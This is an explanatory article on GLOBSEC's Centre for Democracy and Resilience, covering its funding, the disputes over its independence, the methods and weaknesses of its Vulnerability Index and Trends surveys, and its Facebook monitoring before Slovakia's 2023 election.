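# GLOBSEC's Centre for Democracy and Resilience and its research on disinformation

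## What the Centre is, what it does and who pays for it

GLOBSEC is a non-governmental think tank in Bratislava, Slovakia, that organises a large annual conference on international security. Its Centre for Democracy and Resilience studies how foreign states and domestic political actors manipulate information in Central and Eastern Europe, the formerly communist countries from Estonia to Bulgaria. The Centre scores countries on their exposure to foreign influence, surveys public opinion, monitors social media before elections and advises governments and the European Union on regulating online platforms.

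### From a pro-NATO association to a research centre

A group of Slovak diplomats founded the Slovak Atlantic Commission in 1993, the year Slovakia became independent, to help bring the country into NATO and the EU. Slovakia joined both in 2004. In 2005, students led by Róbert Vass, now GLOBSEC's president, started a security conference within the Commission. The conference, now called the GLOBSEC Forum, grew larger than the Commission itself. In 2016 the whole network of related bodies took the name GLOBSEC, and its think tank, which includes the Centre, became the GLOBSEC Policy Institute. GLOBSEC calls itself independent and non-partisan in its entry on the website of the EU's disinformation code, disinfocode.eu's *Globsec*, and still presents its work as a continuation of the Commission's. Its annual overview, GLOBSEC (2024), reported more than 80 staff and over 1,500 attendees at the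 2023 Forum.

The Centre's forerunner was GLOBSEC's Strategic Communication Programme, the name used in the 2019 opinion survey. Strategic communication is a state's planned effort to explain its policies and answer hostile claims about them. The Centre now has a wider mission, which, according to GLOBSEC's page *Centre for Democracy & Resilience*, covers research on information operations (organised campaigns to shape opinion), hybrid threats (hostile acts short of open war, such as cyberattacks combined with propaganda), election interference and the regulation of social media.

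GLOBSEC's website listed Dominika Hajdu as the Centre's director in November 2025. Hajdu worked in advertising and for a public affairs agency in Brussels before turning to research on information manipulation, according to GLOBSEC's staff profile, *Dominika Hajdu*. Hajdu's name recurs on the Centre's publications, as does that of Katarína Klingová, who came from Transparency International Slovakia and the European Commission. Klingová was a research lead at the Centre in November 2026, when Kaňuchová (2026) interviewed her for the investigative outlet VSquare about that year's survey, in *What an Election Can Change*. GLOBSEC's staff list also includes three grades of research fellow at the Centre and several associate fellows.

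### Three terms, and why the region

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive people. Someone who invents a false story to mislead others produces disinformation, but a pensioner who forwards it in good faith is mistaken.

Information manipulation is a broader term for any deceptive way of shaping what people see and believe, whether or not each statement is false. For example, someone who picks the one alarming figure out of a reassuring survey misleads readers without writing anything untrue. The Centre warns about cherry-picked survey data, among other tricks, on GLOBSEC's *Center for Democracy & Resilience* page.

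Foreign malign influence is a foreign state's attempt to steer another country's politics by covert, deceptive or coercive means. The term does not cover an ambassador who argues openly for a trade deal. Foreign malign influence need not involve a false story, or any message to the public. For example, Klingová recalled in an interview with Kaňuchová (2025), in *Central Europe at a Crossroads*, that the Chinese government had directly threatened Czech politicians to keep them from visiting Taiwan.

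A researcher who calls a post disinformation needs evidence that it misleads and that someone meant it to. The term "foreign malign influence" requires evidence that a foreign state was involved, which the text of a post seldom provides.

Central and Eastern Europe suits this kind of research because its countries share much of their history but have dealt with it differently. Most of them lived under Soviet domination and later joined NATO and the EU, and several border Russia or Ukraine. Klingová compares Czechia and Slovakia, which were one state until 1993. Czech intelligence services regularly publish reports on Chinese influence operations, and the public broadcaster remains a main source of reliable news. In Slovakia, many experienced journalists have left the public broadcaster, and the national news agency TASR once nearly began exchanging content with Sputnik, a Russian state outlet,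 before a public backlash ended the plan. Klingová links the Czech broadcaster's strength to lower belief in conspiracy theories. This is an expert's interpretation, not the result of a controlled test, since the two countries also differ in their schools, as Klingová pointed out, and in how their politicians treat the press.

### What the Centre produces

The Centre's output falls into a handful of kinds:

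- The GLOBSEC Vulnerability Index, with editions in 2017 and 2021, scores countries from 0 (most resilient) to 100 (most vulnerable to foreign influence).
- GLOBSEC Trends, an annual opinion survey, asks people in the region about security, democracy, the media and foreign powers.
- Election monitors track hate speech and disinformation on social media before a vote.
- Policy papers turn the findings into advice, as in the ten recommendations against foreign malign influence by Hajdu, Klingová and Miroslava Sawiris, which European Sources Online dates to February 2022.
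- Guidance and reports for the EU deal with platforms and AI-generated content, partly under the EU disinformation code, which GLOBSEC has signed.
- Handbooks and analyses in Slovak help public officials to communicate and to answer information operations.
- Workshops and public discussions bring researchers together with officials and companies.

GLOBSEC is also a member of the Central European Digital Media Observatory (CEDMO), a consortium that studies the sources and causes of what its members call information disorders. CEDMO is a regional hub of the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-backed network of fact-checkers and academics. GLOBSEC joined the European network as a partner organisation in 2023 and took part that year in its hubs for Romania, Bulgaria, Czechia, Slovakia and Poland.

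The Centre also does less visible work in public awareness and training. Hajdu's profile lists campaigns in which social media influencers warned their followers about false news, a toolkit for active citizens, and training for civil society organisations. One online course, KnowHoax, teaches about media and disinformation, and another, Hybridne.sk, explains hybrid threats in Slovak. Influencers can reach young people who are unlikely to read a think tank's report, while courses can go into detail with people who already want to learn.

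The best-documented campaign dates from the 2023 Slovak parliamentary election. The Centre published its monitors of hate speech and disinformation and set up Stop Hate, an initiative of 20 NGOs and law firms with its own website. By GLOBSEC's count, the election work as a whole led to 160 media articles in 44 countries. This figure measures media attention, mostly from abroad, although the campaign's audience was Slovak. The same overview has no figures for how many people were trained or what they learned. To show an effect, the Centre would have to test people's ability to recognise manipulation before and after a course, and preferably compare them with people who had not taken it.

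### Who pays

GLOBSEC received almost €8 million from 87 partners in 2023. Companies contributed 42%, institutions (including governments) 38%, and foundations and NGOs about 20%. These shares cover all of GLOBSEC, including its conferences, so they give only a rough idea of the Centre's own funding.

Project funders matter more for the Centre. The National Endowment for Democracy (NED), an American grant-making foundation funded almost entirely by Congress, supported the 2017 Index and the 2023 survey. The Global Engagement Center, a US State Department office responsible for countering foreign propaganda, paid for the 2021 Index. Both appear in GLOBSEC's 2023 donor list, along with the European Commission, the British and Canadian governments, NATO's public diplomacy division, the government of Taiwan and several Slovak ministries. The top band of corporate donors, above €100,000, included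 two banks, Raiffeisen Bank International and the Slovak VÚB, as well as Google, Amazon and the arms manufacturer Saab.

Much of the American money then came into doubt. The Global Engagement Center closed in December 2024, after Congress let its mandate lapse. On 24 January 2025 the new US administration ordered work on foreign aid projects to stop for a ninety-day review, which Review of Democracy's *The Implications of the Termination of US Government Assistance for Civil Society* (2025) describes as a pretext for mass termination. The National Endowment for Democracy (NED) lost access to its funds even though the order did not apply to it, and announced in its *Statement on NED's Funding Disruption and Program Suspensions* that it had suspended support for nearly 2,000 partners. It later secured its money for the 2025 financial year, but the Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades*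 (2025) warned that the NED's $286 million in annual grants might still be at risk.

It is hard to establish how much money the Centre lost as a result, because the financial overview on GLOBSEC's *Transparency* page covers 2023, before the cuts. No partner gave more than about 10% of GLOBSEC's income that year, so losing any one donor would have cost it at most about €800,000 a year. GLOBSEC could survive a loss of that size, but the Centre was at greater risk because American public money had paid for its best-known products.

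In the survey's 2026 edition, GLOBSEC (2026) thanks the polling company HarrisX, which collected the data, for support that "ensured continuity of the Trends" and let the survey expand beyond Central and Eastern Europe. This wording hints that the survey was in trouble, but the acknowledgement gives no reason, and the American cuts are only one possible cause.

### The dispute over independence

The Centre judges how far Russia and China influence the region's politics, and it has done so using money from governments that are rivals of both. A critic would say this disqualifies it from judging. The critic could also point to donors other than Western governments. Taiwan has an obvious interest in how Europeans see China, Saab sells weapons to countries that fear Russia, and Google owns one of the platforms that the Centre wants the EU to regulate.

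GLOBSEC responds with disclosure and internal rules. It publishes the names of its partners, has a policy that no partner should provide more than 15% of annual revenue, and reports that audits of its publicly funded projects have never led to significant findings. The Centre's reports carry their authors' names. GLOBSEC wrote the comparative report for the 2021 Index with partner institutes from other countries in the region, and published an extended methodology with it so that readers can check how a score was reached and dispute it.

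Critics have mostly focused on GLOBSEC's funding. *Slovakia Confronts Its NGOs*, a 2025 opinion piece in Hungarian Conservative, calls that funding "opaque" and notes that a former Hungarian prime minister, Gordon Bajnai, sits on GLOBSEC's board. It disputes none of the Centre's findings on Russia or China. It also quotes Juraj Draxler, a political scientist and former Slovak minister, as saying that everyone who needs to know already knows who pays for GLOBSEC, which is hard to reconcile with the charge of opacity. The charge is wrong about the names of donors but has some force about the amounts, because GLOBSEC withholds exact sums under confidentiality agreements. It sorts companies into bands and gives no figures for individual governments, so an outsider cannot work out what share of the Centre's budget came from the US government.

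Disclosing funders does not stop them from shaping research, because they can pay for one question and not another without altering any results. GLOBSEC openly states its commitment to "transatlantic democratic values" and has roots in a campaign for NATO membership, so it is not neutral about which side should prevail. Its lack of neutrality is a reason to check the Centre's choice of questions as closely as its arithmetic, but does not make the answers wrong. The survey does report results that are awkward for Washington. In 2026, 35% of European respondents saw the United States as a security threat to their country, and 78% opposed its attempt to acquire Greenland. That edition came after the American cuts, so it is weaker evidence about the years when American donors were paying.

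### Pressure on NGOs in Slovakia

The argument over foreign money has been political in Slovakia for some time. Robert Fico returned as prime minister in 2023, and in 2024 the Forum moved from Slovakia to Prague amid criticism from Slovak political leaders, according to European Sources Online's *GLOBSEC Forum 2024* (2024). The Forum was still in Prague for its 21st edition in May 2026, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *GLOBSEC Forum 2026* (2026).

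In April 2025 the Slovak parliament passed a law on NGO finances, which took effect on 1 June, according to MEMO 98's *Ombudsman challenges the anti-NGO law at the Constitutional Court*. Organisations with an annual income above €35,000 had to disclose their funding sources and identify anyone who gave more than €5,000 in a year. Those that did not comply could be fined and eventually dissolved. Fico said the law would increase transparency, while protesters compared it to Russia's legislation on "foreign agents", as International IDEA's *April 2025* (2025) reports. The Slovak law's sponsors cited German rules as their model.

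In July 2025 Klingová judged the law less harshly than the protesters had. She told Kaňuchová that the original draft had closely resembled a foreign agent law, but that the version that passed was more of an administrative burden than a real threat. Klingová worried more about the smear campaigns. In the Centre's 2024 survey, around 35% of people in Slovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria agreed that civil society organisations were foreign agents. A year later, 79% of Hungarians wanted their country to do more to support such organisations, and Klingová concluded that the Hungarian public had grown numb to the attacks. However, the two surveys asked different questions, so the figures cannot show that anyone changed their mind.

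Opposition members of parliament and the ombudsman, Róbert Dobrovodský, challenged the law in the Constitutional Court, which struck it down on 17 December 2025. One judge, Miloš Madar, dissented, the news agency TASR reported in *Constitutional Court Turns Down NGO Law as Unconstitutional*. The majority held that forcing NGOs to reveal their donors' names and the amounts given violates the right to privacy and is unnecessary for transparency or for fighting crime, according to International IDEA's *December 2025* (2025). The ruling mattered to GLOBSEC chiefly because of the amounts, which it did not publish, though it already published its donors' names. Parliament had six months from the ruling's publication to fix the law and did not do so. The law had expired by August 2026, Ščepánová reported for the Slovak public broadcaster in *NGO Law Ruled Unconstitutional Expires*.

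## How exposed countries are: the Vulnerability Index and the opinion surveys

The Centre measures exposure to foreign influence in two ways. The Index combines several kinds of evidence into one score, and Trends is its opinion survey.

### The 2017 Index

The first Index, from April 2017, covered only Russian influence in the Visegrad Group, a regional alliance of Poland, Hungary, Czechia and Slovakia. GLOBSEC's *The Vulnerability Index* rated Hungary the most vulnerable, with 57 points out of 100, followed by Slovakia with 51, Czechia with 38 and Poland with 30. GLOBSEC attributed Slovakia's score to its energy ties with Russia, its politicians' naïve view of the Kremlin, and an opportunistic attitude to the EU and NATO. Poland scored lowest even though its voters had recently elected a Eurosceptic government.

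The researchers rated five areas: public attitudes, the political landscape, the media, state countermeasures and civil society. In *Slovakia second most vulnerable V4 country to Russian influence*, GLOBSEC's Daniel Milo told Shoebridge that they used opinion polls, national policies, intelligence reports and interviews with 38 experts. The experts answered 40 questions, according to The Slovak Spectator's *Slovakia is vulnerable to Russian influence* (2017).

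In the Hungarian country report, *Vulnerability Index*, Hunyadi, Molnár and Szicherle (2017) rated each area on a five-point scale. State countermeasures (4.19) and the political landscape (4.11) came out worst, and public attitudes (2.25) came out best. Hungarians were much friendlier to the West than their government was, a difference that the country's total score of 57 does not show.

It is unclear how GLOBSEC combined the five area scores into a total. Slovakia's scores of 53, 50, 40, 78 and 39 average 52, but its published total was 51. Hungary's scores, converted from a five-point scale so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 100, average about 59, two points above its published total. GLOBSEC probably gave some areas more weight than others.

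### The 2021 Index

The second edition, from November 2021, covered Chinese as well as Russian influence. It dropped Poland and added Bulgaria, Romania, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia. The donor's requirements determined the choice of countries, as Hajdu, Klingová and Sawiris (2021), in *GLOBSEC Vulnerability Index 2021*, acknowledge. The new edition had five dimensions:

- Public attitudes: answers to 24 questions in an October 2020 poll of 1,000 people per country. Hostility to the EU, NATO or democracy raised the score, as did sympathy for Russia or China, belief in conspiracy theories, and distrust of institutions and the media.
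- Political landscape: six years of speeches, actions and social media posts by the main political parties, plus experts' views on whether members of parliament had promoted Russian or Chinese interests.
- Public administration: corruption, checks and balances, civil liberties, political violence, the integrity of elections, and the state's readiness to counter foreign influence.
- Information landscape: press freedom, the rules for online content, the spread of manipulative content, and Russian and Chinese influence on the media.
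- Civic and academic space: the health of civil society, academic freedom, and Russian and Chinese influence on NGOs.

Partner institutes in each country examined laws, security strategies and politicians' statements. At least 20 experts per country answered an online survey, with at least a tenth of them from each of five sectors: media, academia, civil society, public and private. GLOBSEC added existing ratings of corruption, press freedom and civil society, and data from V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that rates democracies worldwide.

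The dimension scores below come from AALEP's *The GLOBSEC Vulnerability Index*, a reprint of the comparative chapter, and the totals come from MIA's *North Macedonia scores 40 at GLOBSEC Vulnerability Index* (2021).

| Country | Public attitudes | Political landscape | Public administration | Information landscape | Civic and academic space | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia | 61 | 66 | 51 | 53 | 46 | 55 |
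| Hungary | 41 | 43 | 40 | 45 | 51 | 44 |
| Montenegro | 52 | 33 | 41 | 44 | 51 | 44 |
| Bulgaria | 56 | 36 | 38 | 44 | 36 | 42 |
| North Macedonia | 49 | 25 | 42 | 45 | 40 | 40 |
| Slovakia | 48 | 26 | 29 | 33 | 25 | 32 |
| Czechia | 45 | 28 | 19 | 31 | 23 | 29 |
| Romania | 42 | 18 | 28 | 30 | 29 | 29 |

The five dimensions evidently count equally, since averaging a country's five scores and rounding the result gives the published total for all eight countries. Serbia's scores add up to 277, for an average of 55.4 and a published total of 55. Romania's add up to 147, for an average of 29.4 and a published total of 29.

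Equal weighting is easy to understand, but it assumes that universities and NGOs matter as much as the whole political system. Averaging also hides differences between countries, so a government that wants to know what to fix needs the dimension scores. Hungary and Montenegro both scored 44, but Hungary did 11 points better on public attitudes and 10 points worse on its political landscape.

### Why the two editions do not form a trend

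Slovakia's score fell from 51 in 2017 to 32 in 2021, Hungary's from 57 to 44, and Czechia's from 38 to 29. GLOBSEC had changed what it measured, so these figures do not show that the three countries had become safer. In 2017 Slovakia scored 78 for state countermeasures, largely because its security policies, including a national strategy from 2005, took no account of Russia's newer methods. In 2021 countermeasures were one part of the public administration dimension, alongside matters such as civil liberties and political violence, on which EU members tend to do well. Slovakia scored 29 for that dimension, and the difference accounts for about half of the fall in its total.

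Some of the improvement may be real, since Slovakia had updated its security strategy by 2021. However, separating real change from the change of method would require recalculating the 2017 scores by the 2021 rules. The order of the three countries is stronger evidence, because Hungary ranked most vulnerable and Czechia least under both methods.

No third edition appears to have followed. In 2021 the authors hoped to cover more of Central and Western Europe, but a few months later GLOBSEC described its *10 Recommendations* as the Index's final output. The latest scores therefore predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. To follow exposure over time, researchers have to apply the same measures every year. In *Standing Firm?*, Choo and Solis (2023) did this for media resilience in 17 European and Eurasian countries from 2010 to 2020.

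### Problems with the 2021 scores

The 2021 Index treats support for the EU and NATO as resilience by definition. Hajdu and colleagues say so openly, drawing on liberal theories of international relations, which hold that international institutions encourage cooperation and make conflict less likely. The definition makes sense if the danger is that Russia will pull a country away from its allies, since this is easier when the public already wants to leave. But a Slovak pacifist, or a Serb who remembers NATO's bombing in 1999, may oppose the alliance without any prompting from Moscow and still raise their country's vulnerability score.

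The Vulnerability Index lists among its main conclusions that EU and NATO membership makes countries more resilient, but this is partly circular because its definition already counts support for both organisations as resilience. A rough check is to average the scores without public attitudes and the political landscape, the two dimensions in which such support most directly lowers a country's score. Serbia then scores 50, Hungary and Montenegro 45, North Macedonia 42, Bulgaria 39, Romania and Slovakia 29, and Czechia 24. Serbia is still the most vulnerable, and Czechia, Slovakia and Romania are still the most resilient. But Romania is no longer level with Czechia, and Hungary, which belongs to both organisations, does no better than Montenegro, which is outside the EU.

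Distrust of the media also raises the score, although it can be reasonable. The Romanian country report found that 60% of Romanians had little or no confidence in the mainstream media, and that nearly all managers of private television channels had been prosecuted for or convicted of corruption. Many distrustful Romanians had turned to new independent outlets, which the report described as a strength.

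Expert judgement is another weak point. Experts answered GLOBSEC's own survey, and V-Dem's ratings also come largely from experts. They can weigh evidence that statistics leave out, but small panels give unstable results. In Romania, 16 of 18 experts said that Russia had little or no influence on the mainstream media. If two of them had changed their minds, the share would have dropped from 89% to 78%. Experts may also miss influence that a foreign state has hidden. A different institute did the desk research in each country, so differences in how strict the analysts were could produce a gap of a few points between countries.

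With only eight countries, it is hard to test whether those with high scores suffer more interference. Rankings also depend on which countries are included. According to the Vulnerability Index, Austria and Belgium would probably have done visibly better than the best countries in the sample. Slovakia came third in 2021, and The Slovak Spectator called it one of the most resilient countries in the region. The English-language service of the Slovak public broadcaster reported the same study under a headline calling Slovakia "quite vulnerable". Both descriptions had some basis, since Slovakia's total was 32 but its score for public attitudes was 48.

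Other researchers have chosen narrower measures. A Disinformation Resilience Index of 14 countries, which the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018) helped to calculate, has three separate indicators: the population's exposure to Kremlin-backed media, the quality of the country's response, and its vulnerability to digital warfare. The first is closer to what most people mean by exposure to disinformation than opinions about NATO are.

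A high score also doesn't show that a foreign state has been active. Hajdu and colleagues write that the eight countries would still struggle with corruption, weak institutions and threats to press freedom if Russia and China were absent. Much of the 2021 Index therefore measures how well a country is governed.

### Romania's annulled election

Romania's result in the 2021 Index is the hardest to reconcile with later events. Romania tied with Czechia as the most resilient country, and its score of 18 for political landscape was the lowest vulnerability score of any country in any dimension. In 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election. BTI (2026), a country report by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, gives the official reason as alleged foreign interference and adds that the annulment fed public disillusionment and radicalised politics further.

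Defenders of the 2021 Index can reply that a low vulnerability score means only that interference is less likely to succeed than elsewhere, which one annulled election cannot disprove. The official explanation also rests on allegations, and if foreign interference had little effect on the vote, the election is weak evidence about the score. However, defenders who discount a single annulled election also cannot cite a single quiet one in the Index's favour.

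GlobalFocus Center, the think tank that wrote the country report on Romania, described the country's main vulnerabilities as internal in its summary, *GLOBSEC Vulnerability Index 2021* (2021). They included media ownership by corrupt businessmen and politicians. According to the full report, only 27% of Romanians were satisfied with how their democracy worked in 2020. Support for a strong, autocratic leader had risen by 19 percentage points in a year, to 58%. Interest groups could spend money before the official campaign with little transparency, and most of the experts said the body overseeing elections had no mandate to look into foreign interference.

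However, the report also described Romanian elections as free from outside interference, and anti-Russian feeling as an almost impenetrable barrier to such interference. Most of its experts saw no imminent threat from Russia or China. A reader in 2021 would have been worried about Romanian democracy but fairly relaxed about foreign interference in the country's elections.

Part of the problem was how GLOBSEC scored the political landscape. Its partners analysed only political groups that had formed a government, nominated a president or won seats in parliament. Călin Georgescu, who unexpectedly won the first round of the 2024 presidential election, ran as an independent. Ratings of established parties are a poor measure of how ready voters are to abandon them. The polls were a better guide to that, and public attitudes were Romania's worst dimension, at 42. But this was still the second-best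 score for public attitudes among the eight countries, so it did not stand out.

### What Trends adds

Trends covers only public opinion, so it does not need to combine different kinds of evidence into an overall score. It began in 2016 with Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia and grew to seven countries in 2017 and ten in 2021. The 2025 edition covered nine: Bulgaria, Romania, Hungary, Slovakia, Czechia, Poland, Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia. Kaňuchová reports that fieldwork took place in February and March 2025.

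The survey is most useful where people hold views that seem to conflict. In 2017, 76% of Hungarians would have voted to stay in NATO and only 11% to leave. Yet in the 2016 survey, 39% agreed that the United States uses NATO to control other members, and 37% blamed the United States and NATO for the crisis in Ukraine. 44% of Hungarians found Vladimir Putin likeable and 47% did not.

Romanian opinion was similarly mixed. In 2019, 58% of Romanians considered Russia a threat. In the 2021 edition, 38% believed that NATO deliberately provokes Russia by encircling it with military bases, 37% that Western countries often accuse Russia unjustly, and 30% that China's regime could be a role model for Romania. Yet Romanians still strongly supported membership of the EU and NATO.

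### Comparing one year with another

The 2026 survey was much larger. HarrisX (2026) completed 13,730 online interviews between 11 and 19 May in 14 countries: the nine from 2025 plus Ukraine, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. It interviewed 1,010 people in every country except Estonia, where it interviewed 600.

HarrisX gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points for a sample of 1,010. If half of the sample agrees with a statement, the true share of the population probably lies between 47% and 53%. The margin for the difference between two such samples is about 4.4 points, so a three-point rise from one year to the next could be due to chance.

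These margins assume that pollsters pick people at random. The 2017 survey came close. GLOBSEC (2017) used stratified multistage random sampling, in which pollsters divide a country into groups, such as regions, and then select places and people at random in several steps. Interviewers met the respondents in person. The 2026 survey used online panels, whose members have signed up to answer questionnaires. HarrisX weighted the results where necessary to match each country's adult population. Weighting can correct for having too few pensioners, but pensioners who join online panels still differ from those who never go online. This matters a great deal for questions about disinformation, because internet users see different content from everyone else.

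People may also admit an unpopular opinion on a screen that they would hide from an interviewer. If belief in a conspiracy theory were higher in 2026 than in 2017, the cause could be a real change of opinion, a different kind of respondent or more honest answers. To tell these apart, GLOBSEC would have to run both methods in the same year. Comparisons between countries within the 2026 survey are safer, since HarrisX used the same method in all of them.

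Averages across countries are also hard to compare between editions, because the countries surveyed change. Austria took part in 2021 but not in 2025, and the 2026 edition added three large Western European countries, so an average can change even if nobody's opinion does. HarrisX interviewed as many Latvians as Americans, so unless analysts adjust for population, each Latvian counts for far more than each American in a combined figure.

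### Why belief does not reveal its cause

GLOBSEC presented the 2017 survey as an attempt to map the effects of foreign subversion on public opinion. The Romanian country report for the 2021 Index went further, treating agreement with claims about NATO as a sign that information manipulation had worked. Neither survey can establish such effects, because finding that 38% of Romanians believe NATO provokes Russia does not show where they got the idea.

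There are several other explanations. Some people may have reached this view by following the news, since whether an alliance's bases are provocative is partly a matter of opinion. Others may have got it from a Romanian politician with no link to Moscow. People who already distrust the United States may seek out hostile stories about NATO, in which case the belief leads to the disinformation rather than the reverse. And some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them.

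To show that disinformation caused a belief, researchers would need to know who had seen it and whether their views had changed more than those of similar people who had not. They would get stronger evidence from an experiment, by showing a false claim to a randomly chosen half of the participants, comparing the two halves, and correcting the claim afterwards. This would show whether the claim can persuade people, but not how many it had persuaded outside the experiment.

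Hungary shows how much domestic politics can matter. In a January 2017 poll, 60% of voters for the governing party, Fidesz, considered a deal with Russia to expand the Paks nuclear power plant good for the country, compared with less than 20% of opposition supporters. Hunyadi and colleagues suggest that the government's own praise of Russia had resonated with its voters. People who already liked Russia may also have been more inclined to vote for Fidesz. Either explanation could be true even if no Fidesz voter had ever come across Russian disinformation.

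## What the Centre found on Facebook before elections

Before elections, the Centre monitors the political posts that attract the most attention on Facebook, Slovakia's dominant social network. This monitoring complements opinion surveys, which record what people believe but not what they have read. The most detailed example, which the EU co-funded, covers the campaign for the Slovak parliamentary election of 30 September 2023. Fico's party, Smer, was leading the polls after more than three years in opposition.

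### How the Centre chose pages and posts

The researchers first drew up lists of public Facebook pages. For the first weekly report, GLOBSEC's *Pre-election Monitoring of Facebook in Slovak Information Space* (2023), they sorted 320 pages into four groups:

- Problematic sources (158 pages): pages that two Slovak organisations, Konšpirátori.sk and Gerulata Technologies, had listed for spreading disinformation, conspiracy theories, or extremist or pro-Russian content. The Centre added others that regularly posted such material to a large audience.
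- Pro-democratic actors (90 pages): NGOs, fact-checkers, influencers and satirists whose political posts fitted what the Centre considers basic democratic values.
- State institutions (34 pages): ministries, the police and other authorities.
- The Hungarian minority (38 pages): media, parties and politicians publishing in Hungarian.

The first two groups included Czech pages, since many Slovaks read them. The researchers excluded parties, candidates and mainstream media from both groups because other organisations were already monitoring them.

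The researchers collected posts with Gerulata's software and CrowdTangle, a tool that belonged to Facebook's owner, Meta. They then ranked each group's posts by interactions, selected the top 20 and removed posts unrelated to the election.

After two weekly reports, the Centre changed which groups it monitored. It kept the problematic sources, dropped the other three groups and added political actors, meaning the public pages of parties, members of parliament, candidates and other senior politicians. For the final report, *Pre-election Monitoring of Facebook in the Slovak Information Space*, Strauszová, Nemečkayová and Kazaz (2023) took 20 posts from each of these two groups for each of the 11 weeks from 1 July to 15 September, 440 in all. They noted the themes of every post and whom it attacked, but analysed only the first five minutes of videos.

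### Who drew the most interactions

Smer and its politicians published half of the 220 most popular posts by political actors. Fico's page accounted for 27%, and he had the top post in 7 of the 11 weeks. The far-right party Republika came second with 28%. Both parties had spent far less on Facebook advertising than their rivals. Strauszová and colleagues introduce some of these percentages as measures of interactions, but according to their chart captions they are percentages of posts.

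Among the problematic sources, the pro-Russian motorcycle group BRAT za BRATA (Brother for Brother) had 20% of the top posts. Eduard Chmelár, an adviser to a Smer deputy speaker of parliament, had 17%.

Strauszová and colleagues found themes that deepen distrust in 60% of the whole sample. Attacks on the independence of the media appeared in 19% of posts in both groups. Politicians wrote more often about their own persecution (21%) and about being the only people who could fix the country (20%). For this last theme, the researchers report 217 posts in one passage but 43 by politicians and 2 by problematic sources in another. The second count fits their percentages, so the first is probably a mistake.

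Pro-Russian themes appeared in 15% of the problematic sources' posts and 10% of the whole sample, which suggests a figure of about 5% for the politicians' posts. BRAT za BRATA published 69% of the pro-Russian posts. Most of them focused on cultural and historical ties with Russia, and only 12% blamed the United States or NATO for the war in Ukraine.

Politicians' posts drew more than twice as many interactions as those from problematic sources. The daily totals in GLOBSEC's August report, which cover the top 80 posts in each group, add up to about 980,000 interactions for politicians and 440,000 for problematic sources. This is consistent with *Disinformation Landscape in Slovakia* (Dubóczi and Ružičková, 2023), which describes politicians as the people who bring disinformation into mainstream debate.

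The problematic sources looked more dominant in the weekly reports, where they competed with satirists and ministries. The table shows the total interactions for the top three posts in each group.

| Group | 29 July–4 August | 5–11 August |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic sources | 48,287 | 48,429 |
| Pro-democratic actors | 20,346 | 12,909 |
| State institutions | 11,609 | 3,735 |
| Hungarian minority | 7,200 | 5,452 |

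GLOBSEC calculated that problematic sources' share of the total rose from 55% to 69% in the second week, and attributed this unusually strong result to coordinated communication on one topic. But these sources' top three posts had only 142 more interactions than the week before. Their share rose because the other groups' posts got fewer interactions. A percentage based on twelve posts can change that much in a week without any coordination.

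In the first week, shares made up 42% of the interactions with the top problematic posts and less than 5% of those with the top pro-democratic ones. Sharing puts a post in front of the sharer's friends, which helps explain how a Czech page with 15,000 followers could outperform Zomri, a Slovak satirical page with 401,000.

### One story through the reports

In early August a former journalist, Martin Daňo, published paparazzi-style footage of an investigative reporter from the daily Denník N on holiday with a judge. Both women had worked on high-level corruption cases. Commentators accused the judge of leaking court files to the reporter. Both denied any conflict of interest, and the newspaper's editor said the reporter had already given up much of her investigative work to avoid one.

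On 6 August the page Matovičov cirkus (Matovič's Circus) posted a clip from the video, and the clip drew 16,591 interactions. The next day another problematic source, Hrica Lubos, published a video attacking the reporter, which drew 21,749. Twelve of that week's top 20 posts from problematic sources were about the story, and together they drew over 87,000 interactions. Fico's video about the story drew 28,900, more than any other post in either group that month.

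As the story spread, a reasonable question about one judge's impartiality grew into claims that the mainstream media could not be trusted and that courts had jailed innocent people, mixed with insults about the women's private lives. It is unclear whether Fico started the spread or joined in later. GLOBSEC credits him with the first push in the summary of its August report, but later in the report describes him as popularising the story further.

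Another big theme of the month was the claim that Slovakia was becoming a police state, which Smer politicians made after the police arrested Tibor Gašpar, a former police chief standing for the party. Politicians wrote 26 posts on this theme, 20 of them from Smer, while problematic sources contributed only five.

### What makes a source problematic

The label depends on several judgements. Konšpirátori.sk, a public database founded in 2016 partly to warn advertisers, assesses websites for disinformation, false health advice, conspiracy theories, extremism and breaches of journalistic ethics. Gerulata sells tools for monitoring propaganda. The Centre combined their lists and added pages it chose itself. It gave no numerical threshold for how often a page had to mislead or how large its audience had to be.

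The criteria also mix falsehood with opinion, because a page can qualify by spreading pro-Kremlin narratives, some of which are views that nobody can prove false. The label applies to whole pages, so people who interact with a problematic source are not necessarily interacting with disinformation. For example, the third most popular post from these sources quoted a politician as saying that marriage is a union of a man and a woman. Another popular post was a satirical song about a party that had promised €500 to everyone who voted.

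Zomri, which the Centre classed as pro-democratic, published similar satire. GLOBSEC said that one of Zomri's posts indirectly eroded trust in all the parties it depicted. When a problematic source published a post like that, the researchers could count it as part of an effort to deepen distrust.

Problematic sources were also hard to separate from politicians. The Centre excluded political entities from the problematic sources but included Chmelár, whose posts often praised Smer, and Televízia Slovan, whose two presenters won seats in parliament for the Slovak National Party (SNS). Counting these pages as political would have widened the politicians' lead.

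The label is still not arbitrary, since BRAT za BRATA regularly shared content from the Russian embassy. But two careful researchers could disagree about many of the other pages. The Centre could measure this disagreement by having several people classify the same pages and posts independently, though Strauszová and colleagues report no such test.

### What interactions leave out

Counting interactions is a good way to find out which public pages and themes draw the most response. GLOBSEC often calls the total "reach", a word that usually means the number of people who saw a post. The count leaves out people who read a post without reacting and includes opponents who comment in anger. Some of the interactions on Czech pages came from people who could not vote in Slovakia.

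The ranking also can't be used to identify who coordinated a campaign, because pages may pick up a popular story independently. That requires a different kind of study, such as the one the Investigative Center of Ján Kuciak carried out after a hoax before the 2024 presidential election. The center examined the accounts behind the reactions to a video by the hoax's main promoter. VSquare reported that almost half of the shares and comments came from profiles that behaved inauthentically.

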